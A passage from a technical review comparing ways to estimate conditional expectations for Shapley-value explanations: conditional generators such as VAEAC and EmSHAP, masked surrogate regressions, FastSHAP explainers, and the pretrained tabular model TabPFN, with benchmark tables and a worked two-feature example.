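| 50 | 5,000 | 0.0531 | 0.0484 | 0.0458 | 0.0493 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.0510 | 0.0444 | 0.0452 | 0.0495 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.1024 | 0.0594 | 0.0555 | 0.0566 |
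| 100 | 10,000 | 0.1013 | 0.0504 | 0.0558 | 0.0571 |
| 250 | 10,000 | 0.5175 | 0.1842 | 0.1612 | 0.1467 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 0.6891 | 0.1474 | 0.1658 | 0.1544 |

Errors are comparable within a row but not between different numbers of features, because the predictions themselves vary more when there are more features.

With five features, VAEAC had the lowest error even with 100 training rows, which is surprising for a model with 18,724 weights. Olsen and colleagues point out that a row with M features can be masked in 2^M ways, so 100 rows with five features give 3,200 different training cases. But these cases are not independent, and they contain no more information than the original 100 rows. With ten features and 100 rows, VAEAC's error was only slightly lower than the Gaussian method's (0.0461 against 0.0464), and the Gaussian method estimated v(S) itself more accurately.

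Matched masking greatly reduced the error with 250 features, but uniform masking was slightly better with 25. With 250 features and 25,000 rows, the error was 0.1474 under matched masking and 0.6891 under uniform masking. More data did not help uniform masking with 250 features, since its error was lower with 10,000 rows than with 25,000.

The Gaussian method performed best with 50 and 100 features when there were 5,000 rows, and the copula did with 250 features and 10,000 rows. Both methods make the wrong assumption about these data, and with five or ten features neither improved with more than 1,000 rows. But they have far less to estimate than a neural network does, which helps when there are many features and not enough rows. Olsen and colleagues also tested a distribution closer to the normal one, where VAEAC only matched the two methods.

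Further tests used a linear f and a mix of continuous and categorical features. With four features and 1,000 rows, assuming independence gave an error of 0.029 when the features were independent, compared with 0.077 for VAEAC. When the underlying correlation was 0.5, the error was 0.354 assuming independence, 0.115 for a method that fits a separate decision tree to each coalition, and 0.079 for VAEAC. The trees usually did better than VAEAC when there were only three or four features, all categorical.

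These results date from 2022 and do not include surrogate models. Olsen and colleagues used the same network size throughout and ran the competing methods with default settings, so better tuning could change the close results. The advantage of matched masking with 100 or more features is too large to dismiss as an effect of tuning.

### Other conditional generators

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replace the autoencoder with an energy-based model in *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*. Their method, EmSHAP, trains a network g that gives every row a number called its energy, which is lower for more plausible rows. The probability of the missing values is

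$$p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\approx\frac{\exp\bigl(-g(x_{\bar S},x_S)\bigr)}{Z(x_S)}$$

where Z is the total of the numerator over all possible missing values. This form can represent very irregular distributions, because g can be any network, but Z is too large a sum to compute exactly. EmSHAP therefore uses a second network to propose likely missing values and estimates Z from a weighted sample of them. The second network is a gated recurrent unit, which takes in the masked features one at a time and keeps a running memory of them. Lu and colleagues chose it to make the result less sensitive to the order of the features.

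EmSHAP also changes the masking scheme, hiding each feature with a probability that rises during training, for example from 0.2 to 0.8, so that training starts with easy cases. This covers more coalition sizes than a fixed probability of 0.5 does. But with 250 features, it would still almost never leave fewer than 30 or more than 220 features known.

Lu and colleagues prove that, for an f with outputs between 0 and 1, EmSHAP's average error in v(S) is at most √(π/(2K)) plus a small constant. The first term comes from using only K samples and is about 0.08 when K is 250. Their bound for VAEAC has an extra term for amortisation error, because VAEAC uses one encoder for all rows instead of finding the best distribution of z for each. These bounds don't prove that EmSHAP is more accurate in practice, because they assume that EmSHAP's estimated distribution is already close to the true one, and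 a method with a higher upper bound can still have a lower error.

Lu and colleagues also report better results than VAEAC and four other methods on images, text, census incomes and the oil temperature of electrical transformers. They scored each method by how strongly the model's output depended on the features that the method ranked highly, because the true Shapley values are unknown for these data. As with the loan experiment in the previous section, this score does not directly measure how accurately a method estimates conditional expectations.

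Other generators were designed to fill in missing data in general. In *Posterior Matching for Arbitrary Conditioning*, Strauss and Oliva (2022) start with an ordinary variational autoencoder and add the ability to condition on any set of features, without changing the original model. This could suit an analyst who already has an autoencoder trained on the right data.

GAIN uses adversarial training, in which one network fills in values and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It does not use the hidden values in training, so it suits data with real gaps but ignores known values when the rows are complete. Ivanov and colleagues found that VAEAC could learn to complete a handwritten digit from a single horizontal line of pixels, but GAIN could not. Small coalitions in a Shapley explanation pose the same kind of problem, because most features must be filled in from only a few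 known ones.

The Universal Marginalizer, another model in the comparison, outputs a separate distribution for each missing feature. Sampling from these distributions independently would lose the dependence among the missing features. Preserving this dependence requires filling in one feature at a time and treating each new value as known before drawing the next, which takes longer than VAEAC's single pass.

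### Practical choices

The best size for the latent vector z depends more on how the data vary than on how many features there are. Frye and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 values and chose the size whose estimates of v(S) came closest to f(x) on held-out data. They chose 2 for the eight abalone features, which are strongly correlated, 4 for the ten features of the drug survey, 8 for the census data and 16 for images of handwritten digits. Olsen and colleagues used 8 throughout and suspected that this was too small for 250 features.

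**Number of samples.** In the running example, the missing x1 has a standard deviation of 0.6 when x2 is known, so the random error in v({2}) is typically about 0.6/√K. That is 0.19 for K = 10, 0.04 for K = 250 and 0.02 for K = 1,000. Olsen and colleagues used 250 and found that more samples brought little improvement. Ten features have 1,022 coalitions that need an estimate, so K = 250 requires 255,500 runs of f for each explained prediction. More samples cannot correct a bad generator. If its values of x1 centre on 1.4 instead of 1.6, the estimate will approach 1.4 as K grows.

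**When to stop training.** The score on the training rows can keep rising after the generator has begun to overfit, so deciding when to stop requires held-out data. Olsen and colleagues held out a quarter of the training rows and kept the version of the model that gave the highest estimated probability to the hidden values in those rows. That probability usually levelled off long before training ended, so stopping early would have saved time. Frye and colleagues stopped early, usually after 100 epochs without improvement. With only 100 rows, holding out a quarter leaves 75 for training and 25 for deciding when to stop, which makes that decision noisy.

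The random starting weights also matter, since poor ones can leave a network stuck with a bad solution. Olsen and colleagues started 15 models, trained each for five epochs, and continued training only the best one.

Training a generator requires only the features, not the predictive model f, so an analyst can train it once and use it to explain any number of models built on the same data. The completed rows do not depend on f either, so a bank comparing five credit models on the same applicants can generate the rows once and run all five models on them. Reusing the generator saves a larger share of the time when training is a larger share of the work. With 250 features and 25,000 rows, training took 488 of the 615 minutes that Olsen and colleagues needed to explain 100 predictions. With ten features and 5,000 rows, it took only 4 of 40 minutes, and most of the rest went on generating samples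 and running f.

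## Training a surrogate model to predict the expectation directly

A surrogate model predicts the conditional expectation directly from the known features, without filling in the missing ones. In the running example, where x1 is missing, it would receive x2 = 2 and return a number close to 1.6.

### Why regression recovers the conditional expectation

Suppose someone knows only the features in S, guesses a number c for f(X), and pays the squared error as a penalty. The expected penalty is

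$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\bigr]=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\bigr)+\bigl(v(S)-c\bigr)^2$$

We can expand the squared error (f(X) − c)² by writing f(X) − c as (f(X) − v(S)) + (v(S) − c). The cross term averages to zero because f(X) − v(S) does when the known features are fixed. This leaves the variance of f(X) given those features, which does not depend on the guess c, plus (v(S) − c)². The best guess is therefore c = v(S), the conditional expectation.

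In the running example with x2 = 2, the variance is 0.6² = 0.36. A guess of 1.6 has an expected penalty of 0.36, a guess of 2 has 0.52, and a guess of 0 has 2.92. No guess brings the expected penalty to zero, because x2 does not fully determine x1.

The choice of penalty matters because absolute error would give the conditional median, which differs from the mean when the predictions are skewed. For classifiers that output a probability for each class, *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities from f and those from the surrogate. The best prediction under that penalty is also the conditional expectation.

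### The training loop

A regression on one set of known features estimates v(S) for one coalition. To cover all coalitions with a single model g, Frye and colleagues average the squared error over both observations and coalitions:

$$\mathcal{L}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(f(X)-g(X_S,S)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

For a neural network, training goes as follows:

1. Run f once on every training row and store the outputs.
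2. Take a batch of rows and draw a random coalition for each.
3. Mask the features outside the coalition.
4. Predict the stored f(x) from what remains.
5. Adjust the weights of g slightly to reduce the average squared error, and return to step 2 with new coalitions.

To explain a prediction afterwards, the analyst masks the observation in the same way and runs g once for each coalition. With a generator that draws 250 samples per coalition, the analyst has to run f 250 times for each coalition.

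The regression methods save the most time when f is slow to run. In a simulation with eight features, Olsen and colleagues needed 15,875,000 runs of f to explain 250 predictions by sampling. The regression methods needed only 1,000, one for each training row.

A surrogate's loss also rises whenever its estimates of v(S) get worse, whereas a VAEAC's training score doesn't depend on f. Frye and colleagues could therefore choose the surrogate network's size and learning rate by computing the same loss on held-out rows. On all four of their data sets, the best surrogate had two hidden layers of 512 units, the largest size they tried.

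### Telling the surrogate what is missing

Like VAEAC, a surrogate needs a stand-in value for each missing feature. Zero alone is ambiguous, because the same input can then require two different outputs, and a function can return only one. In the running example, the input (0, 2) could mean that x1 is known to be 0, in which case the correct output is 0, or that x1 is missing and x2 is 2, in which case the correct output is 1.6.

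Olsen and colleagues solve this by adding the mask used in VAEAC, which indicates whether each feature is missing. The two cases then become (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 0). Frye and colleagues instead mark missing features with −1. This works for features such as counts, but a standardised feature often takes values near −1 and would need a more extreme marker.

For models that do not train in batches, such as random forests, Olsen and colleagues write out every combination of row and coalition in advance. Take the observation (4, 7, 1) from the previous section and suppose that f returns 10 for it. With three features, this one observation becomes six training rows:

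| Known features | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 missing | x2 missing | x3 missing | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| x2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| x1, x2 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| x1, x3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| x2, x3 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The target is 10 in every row, even though the correct value of v(S) usually differs between rows. The surrogate learns to average because other observations with x1 close to 4 produce rows that resemble the first one but have different targets, and the squared error pulls its output towards the mean of those rows' targets. The surrogate must be smooth enough to pool similar rows, since one that fitted every training row as closely as possible would only reproduce the averages over exact matches.

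With 1,000 observations, the table has 254,000 rows for eight features and about 65.5 million for 16. Neural networks avoid this growth by sampling coalitions during training.

### Drawing coalitions to match the Shapley weights

The masking scheme matters in practice, as it does for VAEAC, because a real network has limited capacity and training time. With unlimited data and a flexible enough surrogate, any scheme that gave every coalition some chance of appearing would work equally well, because the best prediction for one coalition does not depend on how often the others appear.

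Frye and colleagues draw coalitions according to the weights in the Shapley formula. Since each coalition size has the same total weight, two steps are enough:

1. Choose a size, with every size equally likely.
2. Choose a coalition of that size, with every such coalition equally likely.

Shuffling the features and cutting the list at a random point selects a coalition size and a coalition of that size, each uniformly. With ten features, coalitions of sizes 1 to 9 need an estimate. A particular coalition with one known feature has probability 1/9 × 1/10 = 1/90, while a particular coalition with five has probability 1/9 × 1/252 = 1/2,268.

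Jethani and colleagues use the Shapley kernel, the weights that Kernel SHAP gives to coalitions. It favours very small and very large coalitions even more, with the total weight of coalitions of size s proportional to 1/(s(M − s)). The table shows how the schemes divide their draws with ten features, excluding the empty and full coalitions.

| Masking scheme | One known feature | Three known | Five known |
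|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (each feature hidden with probability ½) | 1.0% | 11.7% | 24.7% |
| Size first, then coalition | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Shapley kernel | 19.6% | 8.4% | 7.1% |

Olsen and colleagues kept uniform masking for their own neural surrogate but added paired sampling. Each row enters the batch twice, once with only the features in S known and once with only the others known, which they say makes training more stable. Theirs was the most accurate surrogate in several simulations. But it also differed from Frye and colleagues' version in its encoding, architecture and training, so the result does not show that uniform masking is better. With eight features, every coalition comes up often anyway. The VAEAC results with 250 features suggest that uniform masking would be a poor choice for a surrogate with that many features too.

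### The target decides which expectation the surrogate learns

Nothing in the surrogate's input determines whether it learns the conditional or the marginal expectation. That depends on the target.

For the conditional expectation, the target is f(x) for the intact row, so the hidden features keep their real relationship with the known ones. For the marginal expectation, the analyst replaces the hidden features with values from another row chosen at random and uses f of the completed row as the target. The hidden features' values are then independent of the known ones, and the best prediction is the average of f over the hidden features' overall distribution.

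The running example confirms this. When x2 is known, the slope of the best straight-line prediction is the covariance between x2 and the target divided by the variance of x2.

- **Intact rows:** the target is x1 from the same row. The slope is 0.8/1 = 0.8, so the surrogate learns 0.8 × x2 and returns 1.6 at x2 = 2.
- **Mixed rows:** the target is x1 from an unrelated row. The covariance is 0, so the surrogate learns to return 0 whatever x2 is.

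These are the conditional and marginal values of v({2}) from the first section. An analyst who shuffles features while preparing the training data will therefore get marginal explanations, and the attributions will still add up to 2.

The marginal variant takes more computation to train because f has to run again on every mixed row. Its targets are also noisier in this example, with a variance of 1 around the best prediction instead of 0.36. But once trained, the surrogate needs only one run per coalition instead of an average over many background rows.

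Other targets are compromises between the two. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a value function that, in its simplest form, draws the missing features independently of the known ones but keeps only completed rows that fall in the region of real data. It suggests regression as one way to estimate this function. In the running example, suppose the region of real data is where x1 is within 1.2 of 0.8 × x2. At x2 = 2, only draws of x1 between 0.4 and 2.8 are kept, and their average is about 1.05.

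One can also train the surrogate on the real outcome y, such as whether the borrower defaulted, instead of on f(x). *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2023) shows that this gives the same answer if f(x) is exactly the expected outcome given all the features. If f has errors, a surrogate trained on y will leave them out, and the attributions will describe the data more than the model.

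### One surrogate or a separate regression for each coalition

Separate regression needs no masking value or indicators, because each coalition's model takes only the known features as inputs. However, it requires 254 models for eight features, and that number roughly doubles with each extra feature.

With only a few features, separate regression can still be the cheaper option. Olsen and colleagues measured the processor time needed to train each method on 1,000 rows with eight features and explain 250 predictions:

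| Type of regression | Separate models | One surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Generalised additive (a sum of curves) | 39 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Projection pursuit (curves of weighted sums) | 1 min 40 s | 3 min 50 s |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 5 min 45 s | 39 seconds |
| Random forest | 59 minutes | 66 minutes |

A surrogate trains only once, but on 254 times as many rows, so it does not always save time. Neural surrogates were much slower, taking about 7.5 hours for Olsen and colleagues' design and 14 hours for their implementation of Frye and colleagues' design. Most of that time went to trying different settings. Default settings would have made the two designs about nine and six times faster, respectively, but somewhat less accurate.

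Separate models can also be simpler. If f is linear and the features are Gaussian, v(S) is a linear function of the known features for every coalition, so a separate linear regression for each coalition has the right form, but a single linear surrogate for all of them does not. Suppose the running example gains an independent third feature that f ignores. The surrogate needs a slope of 1 on x1 when only x1 is known and a slope of 0.8 on x2 when only x2 is known. With these slopes, it predicts 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 instead of 2 when both are known. The slope on x2 has to change when x1 becomes known, which requires a model that can combine the values with the missing-feature indicators, such as a neural network or a set of trees.

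A surrogate has an advantage over separate models for each coalition because it can apply what it learns from one coalition to others. If x3 adds little to x1 and x2, for example, then v({1, 2}) and v({1, 2, 3}) are almost equal, and a surrogate can use the same pattern for both. Separate models would each have to learn that pattern, and independent errors in their estimates would give x3 a spurious contribution. But because all coalitions share the same parameters, a surrogate with too little capacity may lose accuracy on some coalitions to improve on others.

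Chen and colleagues also object that separate models may have little to do with the original model and so do not really explain it. This objection applies when each model learns from the real outcomes. It is much weaker against Olsen and colleagues' version, which learns from the outputs of f. The computation that separate models require is the more serious problem, although pretrained networks such as TabPFN can reduce it.

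### Richman and Wüthrich's conditional expectation network

Richman and Wüthrich developed their surrogate for insurance pricing, where actuaries need to know how each feature affects the expected number of claims. The surrogate uses uniform masking and differs from those above mainly in how it handles the cases where all or none of the features are known.

They train on three copies of the data. The first copy is unmasked and has f(x) as its target, so the network learns to reproduce f when all features are known. In the second copy, every feature is masked and the target is the average prediction. The third copy has random masks and f(x) as its target, as in the ordinary training loop.

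To mask continuous features, Richman and Wüthrich replace their values with those of one real observation, rather than adding missing-feature indicators. They choose the observation closest to the centre of the data among those for which f's prediction is within 0.1% of the average prediction. A fully masked row looks identical to this observation, but that causes no conflict because the correct output is almost the same for both. They also tried a masking value far from the centre, but the network was harder to train. Categorical features get an extra category that means "missing".

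This removes the ambiguity only for fully masked rows. In the running example, (0, 0) would be a suitable masking observation because f(0, 0) = 0 is the average prediction. The input (0, 2) would still have two meanings, with correct outputs of 0 and 1.6. A continuous feature will rarely equal the masking value exactly, but a smooth network cannot jump between the two outputs, so it may also be wrong near the masking value. Adding indicators for which features are masked would be a simple remedy.

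If f is a neural network, the surrogate can have the same architecture and start from f's weights. It then matches f on complete rows before training begins, and only has to learn to handle missing features.

Richman and Wüthrich tested the method on about 678,000 French motor insurance records. On held-out data, the surrogate predicted claims from complete rows as well as f did, with a loss of 23.847 compared with 23.849. Always predicting the average gave a loss of 25.445. This comparison doesn't test the surrogate on partly masked rows. For driver age alone, there were enough drivers of each age to average f directly, and the surrogate's estimates were close to those averages. Larger coalitions have too few matching rows for the same check.

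The conditional and marginal attributions were similar for one driver but differed for a 20-year-old. French drivers need at least ten years without an accident to reach the lowest premium level, so marginal sampling created impossible cases of 20-year-olds at that level, and the premium level received a large attribution as a result.

### Networks that output Shapley values in one pass

With a surrogate, computing each v(S) takes little compute, but an explanation still needs v(S) for many coalitions. FastSHAP avoids these evaluations when explaining an observation by training another network, the explainer, which takes the observation and outputs all M attributions at once.

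The explainer does not need a training set of correct Shapley values. It relies on the fact behind Kernel SHAP, which is that Shapley values are the solution to a least-squares problem. Jethani and colleagues train the explainer to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\textstyle\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j(X)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where S comes from the Shapley kernel and the attributions must add up to f(x) minus the average prediction. For the observation in the running example, v({1}) is 2, v({2}) is 1.6 and the total must be 2. The explainer therefore has to minimise (2 − φ1)² + (1.6 − φ2)² with φ1 + φ2 = 2. Setting φ1 = 2 and φ2 = 1.6 would make the sum too large by 1.6, and the best correction takes 0.8 from each. This gives 1.2 and 0.8, the conditional attributions from the first section.

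FastSHAP makes the attributions sum to the required total by dividing any gap equally among the features. For example, if the total should be 2 and the explainer outputs 1.3 and 0.9, the sum is 0.2 too high, so each attribution falls by 0.1.

Training FastSHAP's explainer requires a very large number of values of v(S), so Jethani and colleagues use a surrogate by default, which computes each value in one run instead of averaging over many samples. On three data sets with 12 to 96 features, ordinary Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. FastSHAP explained 1,000 small photographs in about two seconds, while Kernel SHAP with the same kind of surrogate took almost eight hours, though FastSHAP first needed 11.6 hours of training.

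These figures measure only the explainer's accuracy, because Jethani and colleagues treated the attributions that Kernel SHAP reached after many runs with the same surrogate as correct. If the surrogate returned 1.4 instead of 1.6 for v({2}), both methods would converge to 1.3 and 0.7, and FastSHAP would appear perfectly accurate.

Not all later explainers estimate conditional expectations. *FW-Shapley* (2025), which extends the approach to weighted Shapley values, keeps the masked surrogate. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) adapts FastSHAP to models of physical systems measured on irregular grids. It replaces missing inputs with fixed values, usually zero, so its attributions are not conditional, even though the training loop is almost the same.

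Stiller and colleagues also calculated how many explanations are needed before training saves as much computation as it uses. The number ranged from 11,000 to 370,000, depending on the problem and the competing method. They acknowledge that few people outside industry need that many before the model changes.

### What a surrogate costs

Unlike a generator, a surrogate has to learn from the outputs of one particular f. The bank with five credit models would therefore need five surrogates, and a new one each time it updated a model. Taufiq and colleagues argue that training the surrogate is harder than training f, because the surrogate also has to make good predictions from incomplete inputs. Starting the surrogate from f's weights helps only when f is a neural network.

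Whether the training time is worthwhile depends on how many predictions need explaining. In Olsen and colleagues' timings, VAEAC trained in under a minute but took about 38 minutes to explain 250 predictions, mostly because f was slow. Their neural surrogate took 7.5 hours to train and explained the same predictions in two seconds. The surrogate's total time, including training, would drop below VAEAC's after about 3,000 predictions, or after about 330 if default settings cut its training time by a factor of nine. With a fast f, this number would be far higher.

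An analyst can look through a generator's completed rows and notice errors such as a negative weight or a husband listed as never married, but a surrogate returns only a number, which can look plausible even when it is wrong. Frye and colleagues nevertheless found that their surrogates were more accurate than their generators and varied less across repeated training runs.

Finally, a surrogate estimates only the mean of the output it was trained on. Suppose that, given the known features, a borrower's predicted probability of default is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The surrogate returns 0.7, whose log odds are 0.85, but the average of the two log odds is 1.10. An analyst who wants to explain the log odds instead of the probability must therefore train another surrogate, whereas the rows completed by a generator could be used for both.

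## Replacing training with a pretrained tabular model

Separate regression takes too long if each coalition's model is a neural network that has to be trained. A tabular foundation model saves most of this time because its developers have already trained it on a vast number of tables, and it can make predictions for a new table without further training. Olsen and Christensen's *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tests one such model, TabPFN, as an estimator of v(S).

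### How TabPFN predicts from a table

TabPFN uses in-context learning, so its weights stay fixed when it learns from a table, whereas an ordinary network adjusts its weights. Its input contains the features and targets of the training rows, which serve as the context, and the features of the rows that need a prediction. It returns all the predictions in one pass.

The weights come from pretraining on more than 100 million artificial tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, describes how the company generates these tables. A program draws a random graph of variables that influence one another, fills the starting variables with random noise and computes the rest with a variety of functions. It then picks some variables as features and one as the target. Because every table follows a different rule, the network has to learn a general method for inferring the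 rule from the context.

To estimate v({2}) in the running example, an analyst gives TabPFN a table of 1,000 rows with two columns, x2 and the stored output f(x), and asks for a prediction at x2 = 2. The answer should be close to 1.6. For v({1}), the analyst replaces the x2 column with x1 and asks again. Pretraining provides no information about how x1 and x2 are related, so a small or unrepresentative table can still lead to poor estimates.

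Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN to explain 250 predictions, with eight features and 1,000 training rows. This took 64 seconds on a GPU, or about a quarter of a second for each of the 254 coalitions. The separate random forests in the previous section took about an hour of CPU time. Using TabPFN's default setting, which averages eight passes with slightly altered inputs, raised the total to 210 seconds without meaningfully improving accuracy.

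### Four ways to arrange the context

Olsen and Christensen compared separate regression with three kinds of surrogate. In separate regression, the context contains only the columns in coalition S, so each coalition has its own table. The surrogates keep all the columns and use TabPFN's built-in handling of missing values.

The direct surrogate uses the complete training table as context for every coalition. To estimate v({2}), the analyst leaves both columns in the context and enters the observation as (missing, 2).

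The augmented surrogate hides features in the context too. Olsen and Christensen stacked masked training rows for all coalitions into one table. It was like the six-row table in the previous section, but with missing values in place of zeros and only a sample of rows for each coalition. In the running example, a row might be (missing, 2.1) with a target of 1.7. Their table had about 50,000 rows, the most that TabPFN 2.5 accepts by default.

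The size-specific surrogate is an augmented surrogate with a different table for each coalition size. Eight features need seven tables, each with up to 50,000 rows. A coalition shares its table only with others of the same size, so it gets more rows. The following numbers come from dividing 50,000 by the number of coalitions that share a table:

| Features | Coalitions to estimate | Rows per coalition, augmented | Rows per coalition, size-specific (half the features known) |
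|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 254 | 197 | 714 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 49 | 198 |
| 14 | 16,382 | 3 | 15 |

The last column shows the least favourable size, because more coalitions contain half the features than any other number.

### Results on simulated data

Olsen and Christensen simulated eight normally distributed features. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and features further apart were more weakly correlated. The outcome combined a cosine of each feature with an interaction between the first and second features and another between the third and fourth. They fitted the predictive model f, a sum of smooth curves and interaction surfaces, to 1,000 observations. They then compared each method's Shapley values with the true values for 250 new observations.

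When the data were normally distributed, methods that assume a normal or nearly normal distribution were the most accurate at every correlation, as expected. Generative methods such as VAEAC came next at correlations of 0 and 0.3, with TabPFN close behind at 0.3. At 0.5 and 0.9, TabPFN was more accurate than the generative methods. The accuracy of the first group fell notably when Olsen and Christensen switched to the skewed Burr distribution.

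TabPFN was also the best separate regression and the best surrogate. Simpler separate regressions were less accurate because they could not capture the interactions. Among the TabPFN surrogates, the size-specific one was the most accurate and the direct one did poorly. The conclusions were similar with 100 or 5,000 training rows, but TabPFN did worse when f was a random forest.

### Results on real data

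The true Shapley values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen scored the methods by MSE_v, the average squared gap between f(x) and the estimated v(S) over held-out observations and coalitions. Lower scores are better. They used five data sets: two versions of the abalone data, the diabetes records, wine measurements and census incomes. The ranges for TabPFN cover three versions of the model, each run with one pass and with eight passes.

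| Data set | Predictive model f | Marginal sampling | VAEAC | Separate random forests | Separate CatBoost | Separate TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 numerical features | Projection pursuit | 8.679 | 1.182 | 1.239 | 1.190 | 1.135–1.138 |
| Abalone, 8 mixed features | Projection pursuit | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.259 | 1.213 | 1.142–1.148 |
| Diabetes, 10 features | Partial least squares | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.143 | 0.135 | 0.125–0.126 |
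| Wine, 11 features | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.129–0.145 |
| Census, 14 features | CatBoost | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.029–0.030 |

On the abalone data with mixed features, separate TabPFN improved on VAEAC, the best earlier method, by about 3%. It took about 4 minutes, compared with 12 hours for VAEAC, though TabPFN ran on a GPU and VAEAC on a CPU. TabPFN's lead on the diabetes data means little because f is a linear model there, and separate linear regressions scored 0.126 in two seconds, while TabPFN took 4 to 14 minutes.

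On the wine and census data, where f consists of decision trees, the separate tree regressions were still more accurate than TabPFN. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse on both datasets. That is fair for the census data, where TabPFN took about three days with eight passes and about 11 hours with one, compared with 35 days for tree-based regression. But it understates the gap on the wine data, where TabPFN's error was well above that of the tree regressions and some versions did no better than marginal sampling.

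Olsen and Christensen expected this weakness because regressions had worked best in earlier tests when they resembled f. A tree model's output jumps at thresholds. If f in the running example were 1 for positive x1 and 0 otherwise, v({1}) would have the same jump, and a tree could reproduce it exactly. But v({2}) would be smooth, because averaging over x1 removes the jump. A smooth estimator should therefore be least accurate for coalitions that include the features on which f splits most sharply.

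The surrogates were generally less accurate than separate TabPFN, and the augmented ones were also slower. With eight passes and version 2.5, the size-specific surrogate scored 1.175 on the mixed abalone data, better than every method without TabPFN, but it took more than two and a half hours because each prediction used a much larger context. Surrogates are usually preferred because they avoid fitting many models, but this advantage largely disappears when separate regressions need no training.

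### Why the direct surrogate failed

The direct surrogate was sometimes worse than marginal sampling, which ignores the dependence between features. On the diabetes data, one version scored 0.445, compared with 0.196 for marginal sampling. Olsen and Christensen think pretraining is the cause. The artificial tables probably had scattered gaps but few columns that were missing entirely, whereas every coalition here has whole columns missing.

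The context doesn't help either, because none of its rows has a missing value. In the running example, the context shows that f always equals x1, so x2 looks irrelevant. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), which describes a later version, explains that the model replaces a missing value with the column's average and adds an indicator that the value was missing. The average of x1 is 0, so a network that treated the replacement as a real value would return 0, the marginal answer. To return 1.6, it would have to respond to the indicator by predicting from x2, which no row in the context demonstrates.

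Augmentation adds rows such as (missing, 2.1) with a target of 1.7, which show how f varies with x2 when x1 is hidden. The size-specific surrogate does even better because its context has more rows for each pattern of missing features.

The improvement from augmentation is consistent with the pretraining explanation but does not prove it, because examples in the context could help whatever the cause. A direct test would be to pretrain or fine-tune TabPFN on tables with whole columns missing, which Olsen and Christensen suggest as future work. A surrogate would need this fine-tuning only once. Prior Labs lists eight extensions to the artificial data for TabPFN-3, including spatial patterns and changes over time, but not missing columns.

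### Limits of the approach

Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN versions 2 and 2.5 and expected surrogates to improve as the permitted context grew. Versions 3 and 3.5, released in May and September 2026, accept up to a million rows. With 14 features, this would give the augmented surrogate 61 rows per coalition instead of 3. But each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions, so with 18 features it would have only about 4 rows per coalition. A larger context also makes each prediction slower.

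Later versions reduce this computation by storing the processed context and reusing it for new predictions. This suits a surrogate, which uses one context for many coalitions. Separate regression uses a different context for each coalition, so an analyst would have to store results for each one and would benefit only when explaining more observations later.

Separate regression also becomes impractical as features are added. At a quarter of a second per coalition, 20 features would take about three days and 30 features more than eight years. Sampling coalitions would take less time, but Olsen and Christensen avoided it because it would have added random error to their comparison.

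This limit mattered in a later application, *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (Glomsrud, Bynke and colleagues, 2026), which used TabPFN to predict how easily explosives ignite on impact. The team included both Olsen and Christensen, but with 142 features it chose marginal Shapley values and a sample of 25,000 coalitions. Glomsrud and colleagues call the independence assumption "clearly unrealistic" and expect that conditional values would require reducing the number of features first. That may be too pessimistic, because 25,000 separate regressions would take less than two hours at the speed of the simulation, though tables with dozens of columns would take longer. Neither paper tests separate TabPFN regressions for sampled coalitions.

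TabPFN may also have been trained on some of the test data. One variant of version 2.5 had extra training on real tables, and Olsen and Christensen acknowledge that these may have included some of their five data sets. They consider the effect minor because that training used the real outcomes as targets, not f(x). This is only partly reassuring, since an accurate f gives outputs close to the real outcomes.

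The abalone result does not depend on such exposure, because the variants trained only on artificial tables did almost as well (1.144 compared with 1.142 at best). The wine result is less clear. The variant with real training data scored 0.129 to 0.130 and the others scored 0.142 to 0.145, a difference that could come from exposure or from a general benefit of training on real tables.

Prior Labs releases the weights of version 3.5 for research and evaluation but requires a commercial licence for production use. A bank that used the model to explain its lending decisions would need this licence.

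### Related uses in 2026

Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to causal inference in *ConfoundingSHAP*. They want to find which patient characteristics distort a comparison between treated and untreated people, for example because doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients. Their value function measures the bias that remains when an analyst adjusts only for the characteristics in S. One part of this function is the expected treatment effect given those characteristics, which has the same form as v(S) with the treatment effect in place of f. TabPFN lets them estimate the values for many sets of characteristics without refitting a model each time. The paper extends the approach to a new problem but does not further test how accurately TabPFN estimates conditional Shapley values for a predictive model.

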